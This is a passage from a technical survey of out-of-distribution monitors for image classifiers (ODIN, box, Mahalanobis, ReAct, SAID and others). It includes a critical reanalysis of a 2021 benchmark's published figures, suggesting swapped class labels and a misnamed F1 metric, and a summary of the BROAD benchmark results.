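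Here ŷ is the predicted class and ε is a small number. The method works as follows:

1. Run the image through the classifier and find the predicted class.
2. Calculate, for each pixel value, whether raising it would raise or lower the softmax value of that class.
3. Move every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises it.
4. Run the altered image through the classifier, and flag the original if the highest softmax value does not exceed the threshold.

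Liang and colleagues often use a temperature of 1,000. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* notes that this is much higher than the temperatures used in calibration, which adjusts softmax values to match the classifier's accuracy. At T = 1,000, without the change to the pixels, the clear stop sign scores 0.3341 and the low-contrast one 0.3337. Both scores are close to 1/3 because a high temperature makes the softmax values almost equal, but a threshold can still separate the two images.

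A high temperature helps because it can change which images score higher. At T = 1, the highest softmax value depends mostly on the closest competing class. At a very high temperature, it depends on the average gap between the highest logit and the others. Suppose a classifier of dogs, cats and trucks gives a clean photograph of a dog the logits (8, 5, −6), since dogs resemble cats but not trucks. An unfamiliar image gets (8, 4.3, 4.3). At T = 1, both score 0.95. But the average gap is 8.5 for the dog and 3.7 for the unfamiliar image, so the dog scores higher at T = 1,000. Liang and colleagues found this pattern in a real pair of images.

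The change to the pixels also raises some scores more than others. For small ε, the logarithm of the score rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradients, which measure how strongly the score responds to each pixel value. If this sum is 200 for a clean image and 50 for a shifted one, ε = 0.001 raises the logarithm by 0.2 for the clean image and 0.05 for the shifted one. Liang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images tended to have larger gradients than most of the unfamiliar images they tested. Those unfamiliar images were of other objects, scenes and pure noise, so the finding may not hold for a familiar object in fog.

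### A shift that leaves the logits unchanged

Suppose a faulty camera adds fine stripes to the photograph of the stop sign. The stripes raise the third and fourth penultimate activations from 0.5 to 3, so a = (2, 1, 3, 3). The logit for "give way" is the difference between these two activations, so it stays at 0, and the logits are still (4, 1, 0). The highest softmax value therefore stays at 0.94 and −E at 4.07. No monitor that computes its score only from the logits can distinguish this image from the clear one.

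Unlike monitors that use only the logits of the original image, ODIN can give different scores to two images with the same logits. It changes each image's pixels using a gradient that depends on the whole network, so the changed images can have different logits. When the perturbation size ε is 0, the pixels don't change and the two images get the same score.

ResNet-50, a widely used network, has 2,048 neurons in its penultimate layer and, when it classifies ImageNet images, 1,000 logits, one per class. The penultimate activations can therefore change in at least 2,048 − 1,000 = 1,048 independent directions without affecting any logit. Whether fog or noise moves the activations in those directions is an empirical question.

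A monitor that reads the penultimate layer could detect the stripes, but some changes disappear before they reach that layer. If the first layer averages each block of 2 × 2 pixels, a checkerboard pattern that alternately adds and subtracts 0.1 cancels out. The pattern then leaves every activation unchanged, so only a monitor that reads the image could detect it.

### Boxes

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, recorded the range of activations that each class produces during training. To build the monitor, engineers do the following for each class:

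1. Run the training images of that class through the classifier, keep those it labels correctly, and record their activations at the chosen layer.
2. Group similar activations into clusters, if one range would be too loose.
3. Store the lowest and highest value of each neuron in each cluster. These limits form a *box*.

In use, the monitor looks up the boxes for the predicted class. It accepts the image if all the activations lie within one of those boxes, and flags it otherwise.

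Henzinger and colleagues illustrate this with a layer of two neurons. The training images of one class produce the activations (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48), so the box runs from 0.30 to 0.52 for the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. The monitor would flag an image with activations (0.20, 0.48) because 0.20 is below 0.30. It would likewise flag the striped stop sign if the third neuron had never exceeded 1 for clean stop signs.

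A box bounds each neuron's value separately and ignores how the values vary together. An image with neuron values (0.30, 0.51) falls inside the box, although no training image combined such a low first value with such a high second one. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) calls this the precision problem. Clustering reduces it by replacing one large box with several smaller ones.

Tight boxes cause false alarms on clean images. If a class has 1,000 training images, a new clean image has about a 2/1,001 chance of falling outside a given neuron's range, because its value is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,001 values. With 84 independent neurons, about 15% of clean images would fall outside the box, and with 2,048 neurons about 98% would. Real neurons are correlated, and many often output exactly 0, so the true rates should be lower. Still, Henzinger and colleagues had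 this problem with German traffic signs, where each class had fewer than 1,000 training images, so they used fewer clusters and enlarged the boxes by 10%.

The softmax monitor is a special case of this method. Henzinger and colleagues point out that it is equivalent to a box around the output layer in which the predicted class's value must lie between the threshold and 1 and the other values are unrestricted.

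### Distances

A distance monitor measures how far an image's activations lie from those of the training images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the *Mahalanobis distance*, which counts a deviation as larger if it goes in a direction in which the training activations vary little. If h(x) is the vector of activations, the score is

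$$M(x) = \max_c\; -\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here μ_c is the average activation vector of class c, and Σ is a covariance matrix, shared by all classes, that describes how the neurons vary together around their class averages. The monitor finds the nearest class and flags the image if that class is too far away.

The two-neuron example shows how this differs from a box. The class average is (0.40, 0.48). If we calculate Σ from the four training images of this class alone, their squared distances from the average are 2.67, 2.67, 0 and 2.67. The image at (0.30, 0.51), which the box accepts, has a squared distance of 5.63, so a threshold of 4 would flag it. Ordinary distance couldn't flag this image without also flagging the training image at (0.30, 0.45), which is exactly as far from the average.

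Lee and colleagues assume that each class's activations follow a Gaussian distribution. They point out that Gaussians with a shared covariance Σ lead to the softmax formula. But other distributions lead to it too, so the formula doesn't show that the activations are Gaussian. Better support comes from their finding that labelling images by the nearest class average, measured by Mahalanobis distance, was about as accurate as softmax.

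A *nearest-neighbour* monitor avoids the Gaussian assumption. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes its score as the distance to the k-th nearest training image in the space of activations:

$$s(x) = \lVert h(x) - h_{(k)} \rVert$$

where h₍ₖ₎ is the activation vector of that training image. With k = 1, the image at (0.30, 0.51) scores 0.06, because the nearest training image is at (0.30, 0.45). Two of the four training images are farther than that from their own nearest neighbours, so this monitor would probably accept the image. With so few training images, it can't tell an empty corner from an ordinary gap. More images would help, but the monitor has to store and search them all.

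Small details in how a monitor computes distance can affect which shifts it detects. For example, if the monitor first scales every activation vector to the same length, halving all the activations leaves the score unchanged, so the monitor will miss the low-contrast stop sign.

### Clipping activations

*ReAct* changes the penultimate activations before another monitor scores the image. According to Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, it relies on the observation that unfamiliar images often produce abnormally high activations, which make the classifier overconfident. ReAct caps every activation at a value b:

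$$\tilde{a}_j = \min(a_j,\, b)$$

The classifier then computes its logits from the capped activations, and the monitor uses them to calculate a score, such as the energy score. Engineers set the cap b at a chosen percentile of the training activations.

Suppose an unfamiliar image produces the activations (1, 1, 6, 0.5). Its logits are (2, 1, 5.5) and its −E is 5.54, so the energy monitor rates it as more normal than the clear stop sign, whose −E is 4.07. Clipping the activations at b = 2 reduces the third from 6 to 2, which changes the logits to (2, 1, 1.5) and lowers −E to 2.68. The stop sign has no activation above 2, so its score doesn't change.

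The cap does nothing for an image whose activations are too low. The low-contrast stop sign scores 2.31 with or without it. So ReAct should help most with shifts that produce spikes in the activations.

Guglielmo and Masana's own method, RAS, adjusts low activations as well as high ones. It replaces an image's highest activation with the average highest activation of the training images, the second highest with the average second highest, and so on. This suits detecting unfamiliar objects, which is what they tested, but it could hide some covariate shifts. Halving every activation doesn't change their order, so the clear and the low-contrast stop sign would end up with the same activations and scores.

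### Sparse features from several layers

Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, published a monitor called SAID in July 2026 that reads several layers. It uses *sparse autoencoders*, which are networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a code with only a few non-zero values. Ideally, each position in the code represents one recognisable feature, such as a colour or a texture. The method has four steps:

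1. Run the training images through the classifier and save the activations at each chosen layer.
2. Train one autoencoder per layer to reconstruct those activations from a code in which only the k largest values stay and the rest become zero.
3. Calculate the average code μ for each class at each layer.
4. For a new image, compare its code z at each layer with the average code of the predicted class, and average the results.

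The comparison uses cosine similarity, which measures whether two codes point in the same direction:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l\in L} \frac{z_l\cdot\mu_{\hat c,l}}{\lVert z_l\rVert\,\lVert\mu_{\hat c,l}\rVert}$$

L is the set of layers and ĉ is the predicted class. The monitor flags the image if S(x) falls below a threshold.

Suppose the average code for "stop" at one layer is (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0). A clear stop sign with the code (0.9, 0.5, 0, 0) has a similarity of 0.99. If fog removes the second feature and activates the fourth, giving (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6), the similarity falls to 0.64. A shift that only halves every value in the code doesn't change the similarity, so SAID responds to changes in the mix of features but not in their overall strength.

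Karmacharya and colleagues applied the method to four layers each of ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. For the transformer, each code has 2,048 positions, of which at most 128 are non-zero at the two earlier layers and at most 384 at the two later ones. With 1,000 classes, the monitor stores 4,000 average codes, which take far less space than the activations of every training image. The main drawback is having to train a separate autoencoder for each layer.

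They also used GPT-5.5, a language model that can process images, to label each feature by describing what the images that activate it most strongly have in common. An engineer can then see which features an unusual image activated, which a single energy or distance score doesn't show.

### Choosing the layers

Henzinger and colleagues read layers near the output because they assume that activations there are similar within a class and differ between classes. This makes sense for detecting new classes, but it can hide covariate shift. If the activations depended only on the class, a foggy stop sign and a clear one would look identical to the monitor.

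Earlier layers retain more detail about the particular image, so Lee and colleagues added them to the Mahalanobis monitor. When Karmacharya and colleagues plotted the transformer's codes, corrupted images largely overlapped with clean ones at the final layer but were separate from them at layers 4 and 7. But ordinary differences between clean images also show up in earlier layers, and a monitor that compares an image with a class average has to allow for them.

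Reading several layers avoids having to pick one, but the monitor must then combine the results. Henzinger and colleagues flag an image if any layer's monitor flags it, which catches more shifts but also accumulates false alarms. SAID takes a plain average, which can miss a shift that appears at only one layer. If the similarity falls from 0.9 to 0.5 at one of four layers and stays at 0.9 at the others, the average only falls to 0.8. Lee and colleagues use a weighted sum and learn the weights from validation samples, so a layer that is useless for those samples gets almost no weight. If the samples contain noise but no fog, however, the monitor may detect noise but miss fog.

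### What each method needs

Engineers must supply different settings and data for each method. *Implemented Monitors*, the documentation for the monitoring software Monitizer, lists a threshold for nearly every method. For the box monitor, it lists the layers and a clustering parameter instead, because the boxes determine which inputs the monitor flags.

| Monitor | Settings | Data |
|---|---|---|
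| Maximum softmax | threshold | clean images |
| Energy | threshold, temperature | clean images |
| ODIN | threshold, temperature, ε | clean images; shifted images for the original tuning |
| Box | layers, clustering, any enlargement | labelled training images |
| Mahalanobis | threshold, layers, ε, layer weights | labelled training images; validation samples for the weights |
| Nearest neighbour | threshold, layer, k | activations of the training images |
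| ReAct with energy | threshold, cap b | activations of the training images |
| SAID | threshold, layers, code size, k | labelled training images |

Some methods use shifted images for tuning, which gives them an advantage in experiments. For each unfamiliar dataset, Liang and colleagues used 1,000 images to choose among ten temperatures and 21 values of ε, then tested ODIN on the rest. They report that the choice of dataset for tuning seemed not to matter, but engineers often have no examples of the shift that a monitor will face. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) therefore changes the search for ε so that it needs no unfamiliar images. Lee and colleagues report that they could tune the Mahalanobis monitor with training images alone and still detect unfamiliar images well. According to Guglielmo and Masana, ReAct and similar methods usually need a set of unfamiliar images for tuning. If one monitor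 has been tuned on foggy images and another only on clean ones, a difference between their scores on fog may be partly due to the tuning.

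## The 2021 benchmark and what its figures show

The suggestion that input monitors are better at detecting changes in pixel values comes from a single sentence in the 2021 benchmark paper by Ferreira and colleagues, who tested one monitor of each type on 79 sets of images. It rests mainly on six of those sets. Some of the published figures for those six contradict each other, which limits the conclusions they can support.

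### The experiment

The classifier was LeNet, a small neural network designed in the 1990s, with about 100,000 parameters. Ferreira and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 and, separately, on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They then added one of three monitors. ALOOC scores the image by its reconstruction error, the box monitor checks the activations of a hidden layer, and ODIN uses the softmax outputs with a temperature of 1,000. Their version of the box monitor first reduces the activations to two numbers, then draws boxes around the resulting points.

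Each test set mixed clean images that LeNet had not trained on with unfamiliar ones. Ferreira and colleagues applied 19 alterations at two severities to both datasets to create noise and what they call distributional shift, which includes snow, fog and rotation. Other test sets contained new classes, ruined images such as black frames, or adversarial attacks, which are small pixel changes calculated to make the classifier fail. The monitor checked one image at a time, in random order, and an alarm cancelled the classifier's label.

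Ferreira and colleagues chose all the monitors' settings using only clean images, and they consider ODIN's original tuning on unfamiliar images unrealistic. Their stricter rule makes the comparison fairer, but they had to devise their own thresholds for ALOOC and ODIN, and those thresholds matter a lot.

### Rotation, snow and fog

The paper itself gives results for 11 of the 79 test sets and refers readers to an online repository for more. Six of the 11 cover rotation, snow and fog, with snow and fog at the highest severity. These are the MCC values, where 0 is no better than chance:

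| Test set | ALOOC (image) | Box (activations) | ODIN (outputs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rotation | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, snow | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 0.47 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| GTSRB, rotation | 0.00 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| GTSRB, snow | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| GTSRB, fog | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

From these results, Ferreira and colleagues conclude that methods that inspect inputs "seem to be more effective in detecting changes in the pixel values distribution". The figures give this some support, because ALOOC, an input monitor, appears to detect pixel changes better than new classes. Over the four tests with snow and fog, its MCC averages 0.25, against 0.07 for ODIN and 0.00 for the box monitor. ALOOC came last in all three tests with new classes, with MCC values between 0.01 and 0.05, even though Sabokrou and colleagues had designed the original method to detect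 such images.

But ALOOC leads in only two of the six tests. It detected fog in CIFAR-10 but was worse than chance on fog in GTSRB, and it did very well on snow in GTSRB but no better than chance on snow in CIFAR-10. Adversarial attacks also change pixel values, and ALOOC's MCC on them was the best on one dataset (0.19) and the worst on the other (−0.23). If monitors that read the image had a general advantage in detecting pixel changes, we'd expect more consistent results.

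ODIN had the best MCC most often across the 79 test sets. Ferreira and colleagues ranked the three monitors on each test set and used a Friedman test to check whether their average ranks differed by more than chance would explain. They then compared the monitors in pairs with a Nemenyi test and found no significant differences at the 95% confidence level. By the usual formula, two average ranks, on a scale from 1 to 3, would have had to differ by about 0.37 for the difference to be significant.

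This doesn't refute the claim about pixel changes, because the test pools every kind of unfamiliar image. A monitor that is the best at detecting snow and the worst at detecting new classes will have a middling average rank. But the benchmark offers no statistical support for preferring input monitors. Ferreira and colleagues' main conclusion is that all three monitors are "no more accurate than a random monitor", which is much more negative than the sentence about pixel values.

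### The rotation rows

ALOOC's MCC for rotation is 0.00 on both datasets, which looks like guessing. The other figures for the same tests show that it can't be. (This and the checks that follow are arithmetic on the published figures, not findings that Ferreira and colleagues report.)

*Precision* is the share of flagged images that belong to the positive class, and *recall* is the share of positive images that the monitor flags. For ALOOC on rotation, precision is 1.0 on both datasets, while recall is 0.71 on CIFAR-10 and 0.45 on GTSRB. A precision of 1.0 means no false positives, so if the test set had contained any negative images, they would all have been true negatives and the MCC would have been above zero. With equal numbers of positive and negative images, for example, a recall of 0.71 and no false positives would give an MCC of 0.74.

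These figures can produce an MCC of 0 only if there are no negative images. The formula then gives 0/0, which software usually reports as 0. The false positive rate is also 0/0 in this case, and it appears in the table as 0.0.

ALOOC's rotation figures cover only one class of images, either all rotated or all clean. They can't show whether ALOOC detects rotation, because that requires comparing the two. The figures for the other two monitors seem to include both classes, and neither monitor did much better than chance. It is also unclear how hard the task was, since the description of the test sets doesn't give the rotation angle.

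### Which images were "positive"?

Ferreira and colleagues define a positive as an unfamiliar image and a false positive as an alarm on a clean one. The false positive rate should then be the false alarm rate, and the false negative rate the miss rate. The table gives both rates as published, with the false positive rate first.

| Test set | ALOOC | Box | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rotation | 0.00 / 0.29 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.32 / 0.81 |
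| CIFAR-10, snow | 0.42 / 0.59 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.08 / 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 0.03 / 0.59 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.21 / 0.81 |
| GTSRB, rotation | 0.00 / 0.55 | 0.75 / 0.16 | 1.00 / 0.02 |
| GTSRB, snow | 0.00 / 0.29 | 0.83 / 0.16 | 0.85 / 0.02 |
| GTSRB, fog | 0.93 / 0.29 | 0.84 / 0.16 | 0.98 / 0.02 |

A monitor with a fixed threshold should flag the same clean images whether the other images in the test are snowy or foggy. Its false positive rate, the share of clean images it flags, should therefore stay constant across tests, while its false negative rate, the share of shifted images it misses, varies with the shift. The published figures show the opposite pattern. ODIN's false negative rate is 0.81 in every CIFAR-10 test and 0.02 in every GTSRB test, including those with adversarial attacks, while its false positive rate ranges from 0.08 to 0.32 on CIFAR-10. ALOOC's false positive rate on GTSRB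 is 0.00 in the test with snow and 0.93 in the test with fog, which is very strange if both figures describe clean traffic signs.

This pattern would make sense if the positive images were the clean ones, and the precision figures also suggest this. When a monitor flags everything, its precision equals the share of positive images in the test set. The box monitor flagged everything on CIFAR-10, according to the published rates, so its precision of 0.14 is also the positive share there. A similar calculation for GTSRB gives a positive share of 0.20.

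Those shares match the dataset sizes if the clean images are the test set and the shifted images are altered copies of the whole dataset. Ferreira and colleagues altered each dataset in its entirety and added clean images that LeNet had not seen. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, so the clean share would be 10,000/70,000 ≈ 14%. GTSRB has 39,200 training images and 12,600 test images, so its clean share would be 12,600/64,400 ≈ 20%. If the shifted images were the positive ones, the shares would be 86% and 80%.

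ALOOC's best result is another check. Suppose the test set for snow on GTSRB contains 12,600 clean signs and 51,800 snowy ones. The published rates imply that ALOOC flagged 71% of the snowy signs and none of the clean ones, which would give an MCC of 0.57. The published MCC is 0.81, which is what ALOOC would get if it flagged all the snowy signs and 29% of the clean ones.

### What an exchange would change

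Someone most likely swapped the two classes, both in the labels and in the alarms. "Positive" would then mean a clean image in the labels and no alarm in the monitor's output. A reader would have to swap the two numbers in each cell of the table to get the real false alarm rate and miss rate.

This exchange doesn't change the MCC. It swaps true positives with true negatives and false positives with false negatives, so the numerator, TP·TN − FP·FN, stays the same and the four sums in the denominator only change their order. The MCC values in the first table would therefore still be correct. If someone exchanged only the labels, however, every MCC would have the wrong sign, and ALOOC's 0.81 should be −0.81.

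The box monitor's design suggests that both were exchanged. Its boxes surround the training points, so most clean images should fall inside them. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. If each class has one box that bounds two numbers per image, a new clean image has roughly a 4/5,001 chance, or 0.08%, of falling outside it. Extra clusters raise this chance, and enlarging the boxes lowers it. If both were exchanged, the monitor's false alarm rate on CIFAR-10 is 0%, about what we'd expect, whereas under the other readings it would have flagged every clean image.

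ODIN's result on GTSRB is also consistent with a full exchange. Ferreira and colleagues set its threshold at the lowest score of any training image, so it should flag very few clean images. It flags 2% of them after a full exchange, but would flag 98% if only the labels were exchanged. The sign of ALOOC's MCC is harder to check, but snow adds sharp detail that is hard for a reconstruction monitor to reproduce, so 0.81 is more believable than −0.81.

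A full exchange doesn't explain all the figures. On CIFAR-10, it would mean that ODIN flagged 81% of clean images, although its threshold was supposed to be below the score of every training image. It also doesn't explain the results for new classes. When the clean images were traffic signs and the new ones came from CIFAR-10, the figures for ALOOC and the box monitor imply that about 80% of the images were positive, while ODIN's imply about 17%. The same test set can't have both shares, so the meaning of "positive" probably differed between monitors. If the box monitor's figures in that test follow the stated definitions, it flagged 79% of clean signs, whereas a full exchange gives 16% in the tests of snow and fog. Ferreira and colleagues tried several settings for the box monitor, which may account for some of the difference.

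Some results may be under the wrong dataset. For snow and fog, the box monitor's false negative rate is 0.00 on CIFAR-10 and 0.16 on GTSRB, and ALOOC's is 0.59 and 0.29. For adversarial attacks, the same values are swapped, with 0.16 on CIFAR-10 and 0.00 on GTSRB for the box monitor, and 0.29 and 0.59 for ALOOC. If someone mixed up the datasets for these two monitors, correcting the error would swap ALOOC's best and worst results on attacks, but its results would vary just as much.

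The exchange is therefore an inference from the figures, and checking how the authors' code assigns the labels would settle it. The code is public, and Ecosyste.ms' *PRDC_2021_SUT_module*, an entry in a catalogue of software repositories, describes it as the module that ran the paper's experiments.

If the inference is right, ALOOC's two successes look less useful. As published, its result for snow on GTSRB means no false alarms and 29% of snowy signs missed. After the exchange, it means no misses but false alarms on 29% of clean signs. For fog on CIFAR-10, the exchange gives false alarms on 59% of clean images, or about six a second in clear weather for a camera that takes ten frames a second. Ferreira and colleagues write that ALOOC misses a good deal but is rarely wrong when it raises an alarm. The exchange would nearly reverse that description for these two tests.

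The exchange also helps explain the failure with fog on GTSRB. ALOOC would have flagged 29% of clean signs but only 7% of foggy ones, so the foggy signs mostly had lower reconstruction errors. The simple fog equation predicts this, because fog removes detail that the monitor would otherwise have to reconstruct. The equation does not explain why fog raised the error on CIFAR-10. The fog's cloud pattern or its brightness might be responsible, but the benchmark didn't test them separately.

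### The F1 column

The paper also gives a score that Ferreira and colleagues call micro-F1, and they describe ALOOC's values as relatively good despite its low MCC elsewhere. For one class, *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

There are several ways to combine the F1 scores of two classes. *Micro-F1* pools the counts from both classes before calculating the score, which makes it equal to accuracy, the share of correct answers. *Weighted F1* averages the two classes' scores, weighting each by the number of images in its class.

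The published figures fit weighted F1 rather than micro-F1. On CIFAR-10, the box monitor labelled every image positive, which was correct for 14% of them. The accuracy, and so the micro-F1, would be 0.14. The F1 of the positive class is 2 × 0.14 × 1/(0.14 + 1) ≈ 0.25 and the F1 of the other class is 0, so the weighted F1 is 0.14 × 0.25 ≈ 0.04, which matches the paper. The catalogue entry for the paper's code lists the Python library scikit-learn as a dependency. The library's `sklearn.metrics.precision_recall_fscore_support` function has separate "micro" and "weighted" options, so it would have been easy to choose one and name the other.

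The difference matters because weighted F1 is generous when one class is much larger. A program that gives the majority answer for every image, without looking at any of them, would score

$$0.857 \times \frac{2 \times 0.857}{1+0.857} \approx 0.79$$

on CIFAR-10 and about 0.72 on GTSRB. ODIN's 0.80 for snow on CIFAR-10 is therefore almost worthless, although it sounds respectable. ALOOC's scores for snow and fog are 0.62 and 0.88 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 and 0.15 on GTSRB. Only 0.88 and 0.94 are better than the majority answer, and they come from the same two tests in which ALOOC has a high MCC. Its 0.83 and 0.62 for rotation come from test sets with a single class, so they don't show anything about detection. The F1 column adds no evidence in ALOOC's favour beyond what the MCC already provides.

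### The thresholds

Even if every figure in the paper is right, the comparison may reflect the choice of thresholds more than the quality of the monitors. ALOOC's threshold is the average training error, so it may flag about half of all clean images, whereas ODIN should flag almost none because its threshold is the lowest training score.

To see how much this matters, suppose two monitors compute the same alarm score. The score follows a bell curve for clean images and the same curve moved up by one standard deviation for shifted images, so both monitors have an AUROC of 0.76. The test set contains six shifted images for every clean one, as CIFAR-10's probably did.

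| Threshold | False alarms | Shifted images caught | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average clean score (ALOOC's rule) | 50% | 84% | 0.29 |
| Exceeded by 5% of clean images | 5% | 26% | 0.17 |
| Most extreme of 50,000 clean scores (ODIN's rule) | about 0.001% | 0.07% | 0.01 |

The same score looks moderately useful with ALOOC's threshold rule and like guessing with ODIN's. Almost the whole gap between an MCC of 0.29 and one of 0.01 comes from the choice of threshold, which Ferreira and colleagues had to make themselves because the original papers didn't give one. When discussing what could have led them to wrong conclusions, they acknowledge that other threshold criteria would have produced different outcomes.

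ODIN's results on GTSRB resemble this example. After a full exchange, it raised false alarms on only 2% of clean signs but missed 85% of the snowy ones and 98% of the foggy ones. The AUROC would show whether a looser threshold could have caught many more, but the paper doesn't report it. Ferreira and colleagues wanted their benchmark to go beyond accuracy and AUROC. That is reasonable for deciding whether to install a particular monitor, but less so for deciding whether it is better to monitor the image or the classifier.

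ODIN's threshold is also very sensitive to small errors. At a temperature of 1,000, the highest softmax value with K classes is approximately

$$\frac{1}{K}\left(1+\frac{g}{1000}\right)$$

where g is the gap between the highest logit and the average logit. The threshold for CIFAR-10 was 0.1007, which corresponds to a gap of 7. The threshold for GTSRB was 0.0237, a gap of about 19. Rounding that number to four decimal places can shift the required gap by as much as 2. A minor difference between how the program scored the training images and how it scored the test images could therefore change the false alarm rate a great deal. This might explain why ODIN seems to have flagged 81% of clean CIFAR-10 images, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm it.

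### The effect on the classifier

Ferreira and colleagues also measured how the system's performance on clean images changes when an alarm cancels the classifier's label, again reporting MCC.

| System | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| With ALOOC | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| With the box monitor | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| With ODIN | 0.50 | 0.64 |

All three monitors made the system worse. Some loss is expected on clean images, where the classifier is usually right and most alarms are unnecessary, but these losses are large. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* proposes measuring this harm as an "availability cost", separately from the safety that a monitor adds.

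These figures also count against the idea of an exchange. If the box monitor never raised an alarm on clean CIFAR-10 images, it couldn't have lowered the score from 0.74 to 0.61. But Ferreira and colleagues report the best settings for this measurement, which may differ from those used in the snow and fog tests. The two sets of results may therefore not describe the same box monitor.

ALOOC was also the slowest and largest of the three. In the tests with new classes, it took 0.22 seconds per image on a laptop processor, against 0.05 for the box monitor and 0.02 for ODIN. Its 43 models for GTSRB took up 99 megabytes, while the classifier took up about 4. ALOOC needs this much time and memory because of its design, not because it reads the image. A monitor that measured brightness or contrast would need almost none of either.

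### Other limits of the comparison

Ferreira and colleagues note that their choice of datasets, and the number of images of each kind, could have influenced the results. The task may have been unusually hard because most of the shifted images were altered copies of training images, while the clean images had not been used in training. A monitor may rate a slightly altered copy of a training image as closer to the training data than a new clean image, particularly if the monitor or the classifier has partly memorised its training data. To avoid this, researchers usually alter only held-out images, as Hendrycks and Dietterich did for ImageNet-C.

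LeNet may also have put the two model-internal monitors at a disadvantage. Its MCC of 0.74 on ten equally common classes corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 77%, while later networks exceed 95% on CIFAR-10. A weak classifier is often unsure about clean images too, which leaves less room for fog to lower its confidence. The box monitor also used only two numbers per image, so it would miss any shift in the activations that left those two numbers unchanged. Its poor results are therefore weak evidence about boxes that use every neuron.

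Finally, the benchmark includes only one monitor of each type. Ferreira and colleagues justify their selection by noting that each method had beaten its competitors in the paper that introduced it. That makes the three monitors respectable examples of their types, but not necessarily representative ones. Contrast monitors and normalizing flows are also input monitors, like ALOOC, and fog that lowers ALOOC's reconstruction error would immediately trigger a contrast monitor.

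## Single-image comparisons on larger benchmarks

The 2021 benchmark used a classifier with about 100,000 parameters and one monitor of each type. Three later studies cover many more monitors, and two of them use classifiers with tens of millions of parameters. All three report AUROC, so the results don't depend on the choice of threshold. Only one tests both kinds of monitor on the same images. The three studies take their corruptions from CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, so the fog and snow are synthetic and there is no rotation.

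### Seventeen classifier-based scores

In 2023, most researchers tested their detectors only on new classes. Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) suspected that such detectors would fail on other shifts, and built a benchmark called BROAD to test this in *Expecting The Unexpected*. The clean images come from ImageNet. The shifted images cover new classes, adversarial attacks, computer-generated pictures, photographs with several labelled objects, and four ImageNet-C corruptions at the worst severity (defocus blur, Gaussian noise, snow and brightness).

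The researchers computed 17 model-internal scores on two classifiers, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT). They didn't tune any score on the shifted images. For ODIN, they used the usual settings, which other researchers had chosen using images of new classes. The table gives the AUROC for seven of the scores, with ResNet-50 first and the ViT second.

| Monitor | Blur | Noise | Snow | Brightness |
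|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.94 / 0.89 | 0.95 / 0.86 | 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.70 / 0.63 |
| ODIN | 0.97 / 0.87 | 0.99 / 0.94 | 0.89 / 0.77 | 0.69 / 0.61 |
| Energy | 0.97 / 0.95 | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.94 / 0.83 | 0.76 / 0.66 |
| ReAct | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.97 / 0.91 | 0.94 / 0.83 | 0.73 / 0.67 |
| Mahalanobis, first block | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.98 / 0.63 | 0.89 / 0.07 | 0.73 / 0.15 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.69 / 0.82 | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.79 / 0.85 | 0.57 / 0.69 |
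| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.93 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.91 / 0.96 | 0.74 / 0.86 |

These results are much better than those from 2021, when ODIN's MCC for snow was 0.14 on one dataset and 0.16 on the other. An AUROC can't be converted into an MCC without more information, but a rough comparison is possible if we assume that the scores of clean and snowy images follow bell curves of equal width. ODIN's AUROC of 0.89 then means that it could catch about 54% of snowy images while falsely flagging 5% of clean ones, and the energy score's 0.94 means that it could catch about 72%. So a monitor that reads only the classifier's outputs can detect heavy snow reasonably well.

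The snow is very heavy, though. ResNet-50 labels 74% of clean images correctly but only 16% of the snowy ones and 6% of the noisy ones. Guille-Escuret and colleagues chose the worst severity because it is hard for classifiers, but it probably makes detection easier than it would be with milder corruptions. Brightness lowers accuracy least, to 56%, and the output scores also detect it worst. The ViT is more accurate on snow (57%), and the energy score detects snow less well on the ViT than on ResNet-50.

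The Mahalanobis scores depend heavily on the layer. After the ViT's first block, the AUROC for snow is 0.07, meaning that snowy images nearly always score as closer to the training images than clean ones do. The same kind of error occurs with plain likelihood on fog, so reading a classifier's activations does not prevent it. The average over all layers reaches 0.96, while the last layer alone reaches only 0.85. The layers in between must supply much of the signal, which fits the separation that Karmacharya and colleagues saw at layers 4 and 7 of their transformer.

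An engineer who picked the all-layer Mahalanobis score from this table would be using hindsight. It is the best single score for corruptions on the ViT, with an average of 0.96, but on photographs with several labelled objects its AUROC is 0.26. Guille-Escuret and colleagues therefore also tried combining scores without looking at any shifted images:

1. Compute several scores for each clean image that the classifier labels correctly.
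2. Fit a mixture of ten Gaussian distributions to these lists of scores.
3. Flag a new image if its combination of scores is improbable, even if each score is normal by itself.

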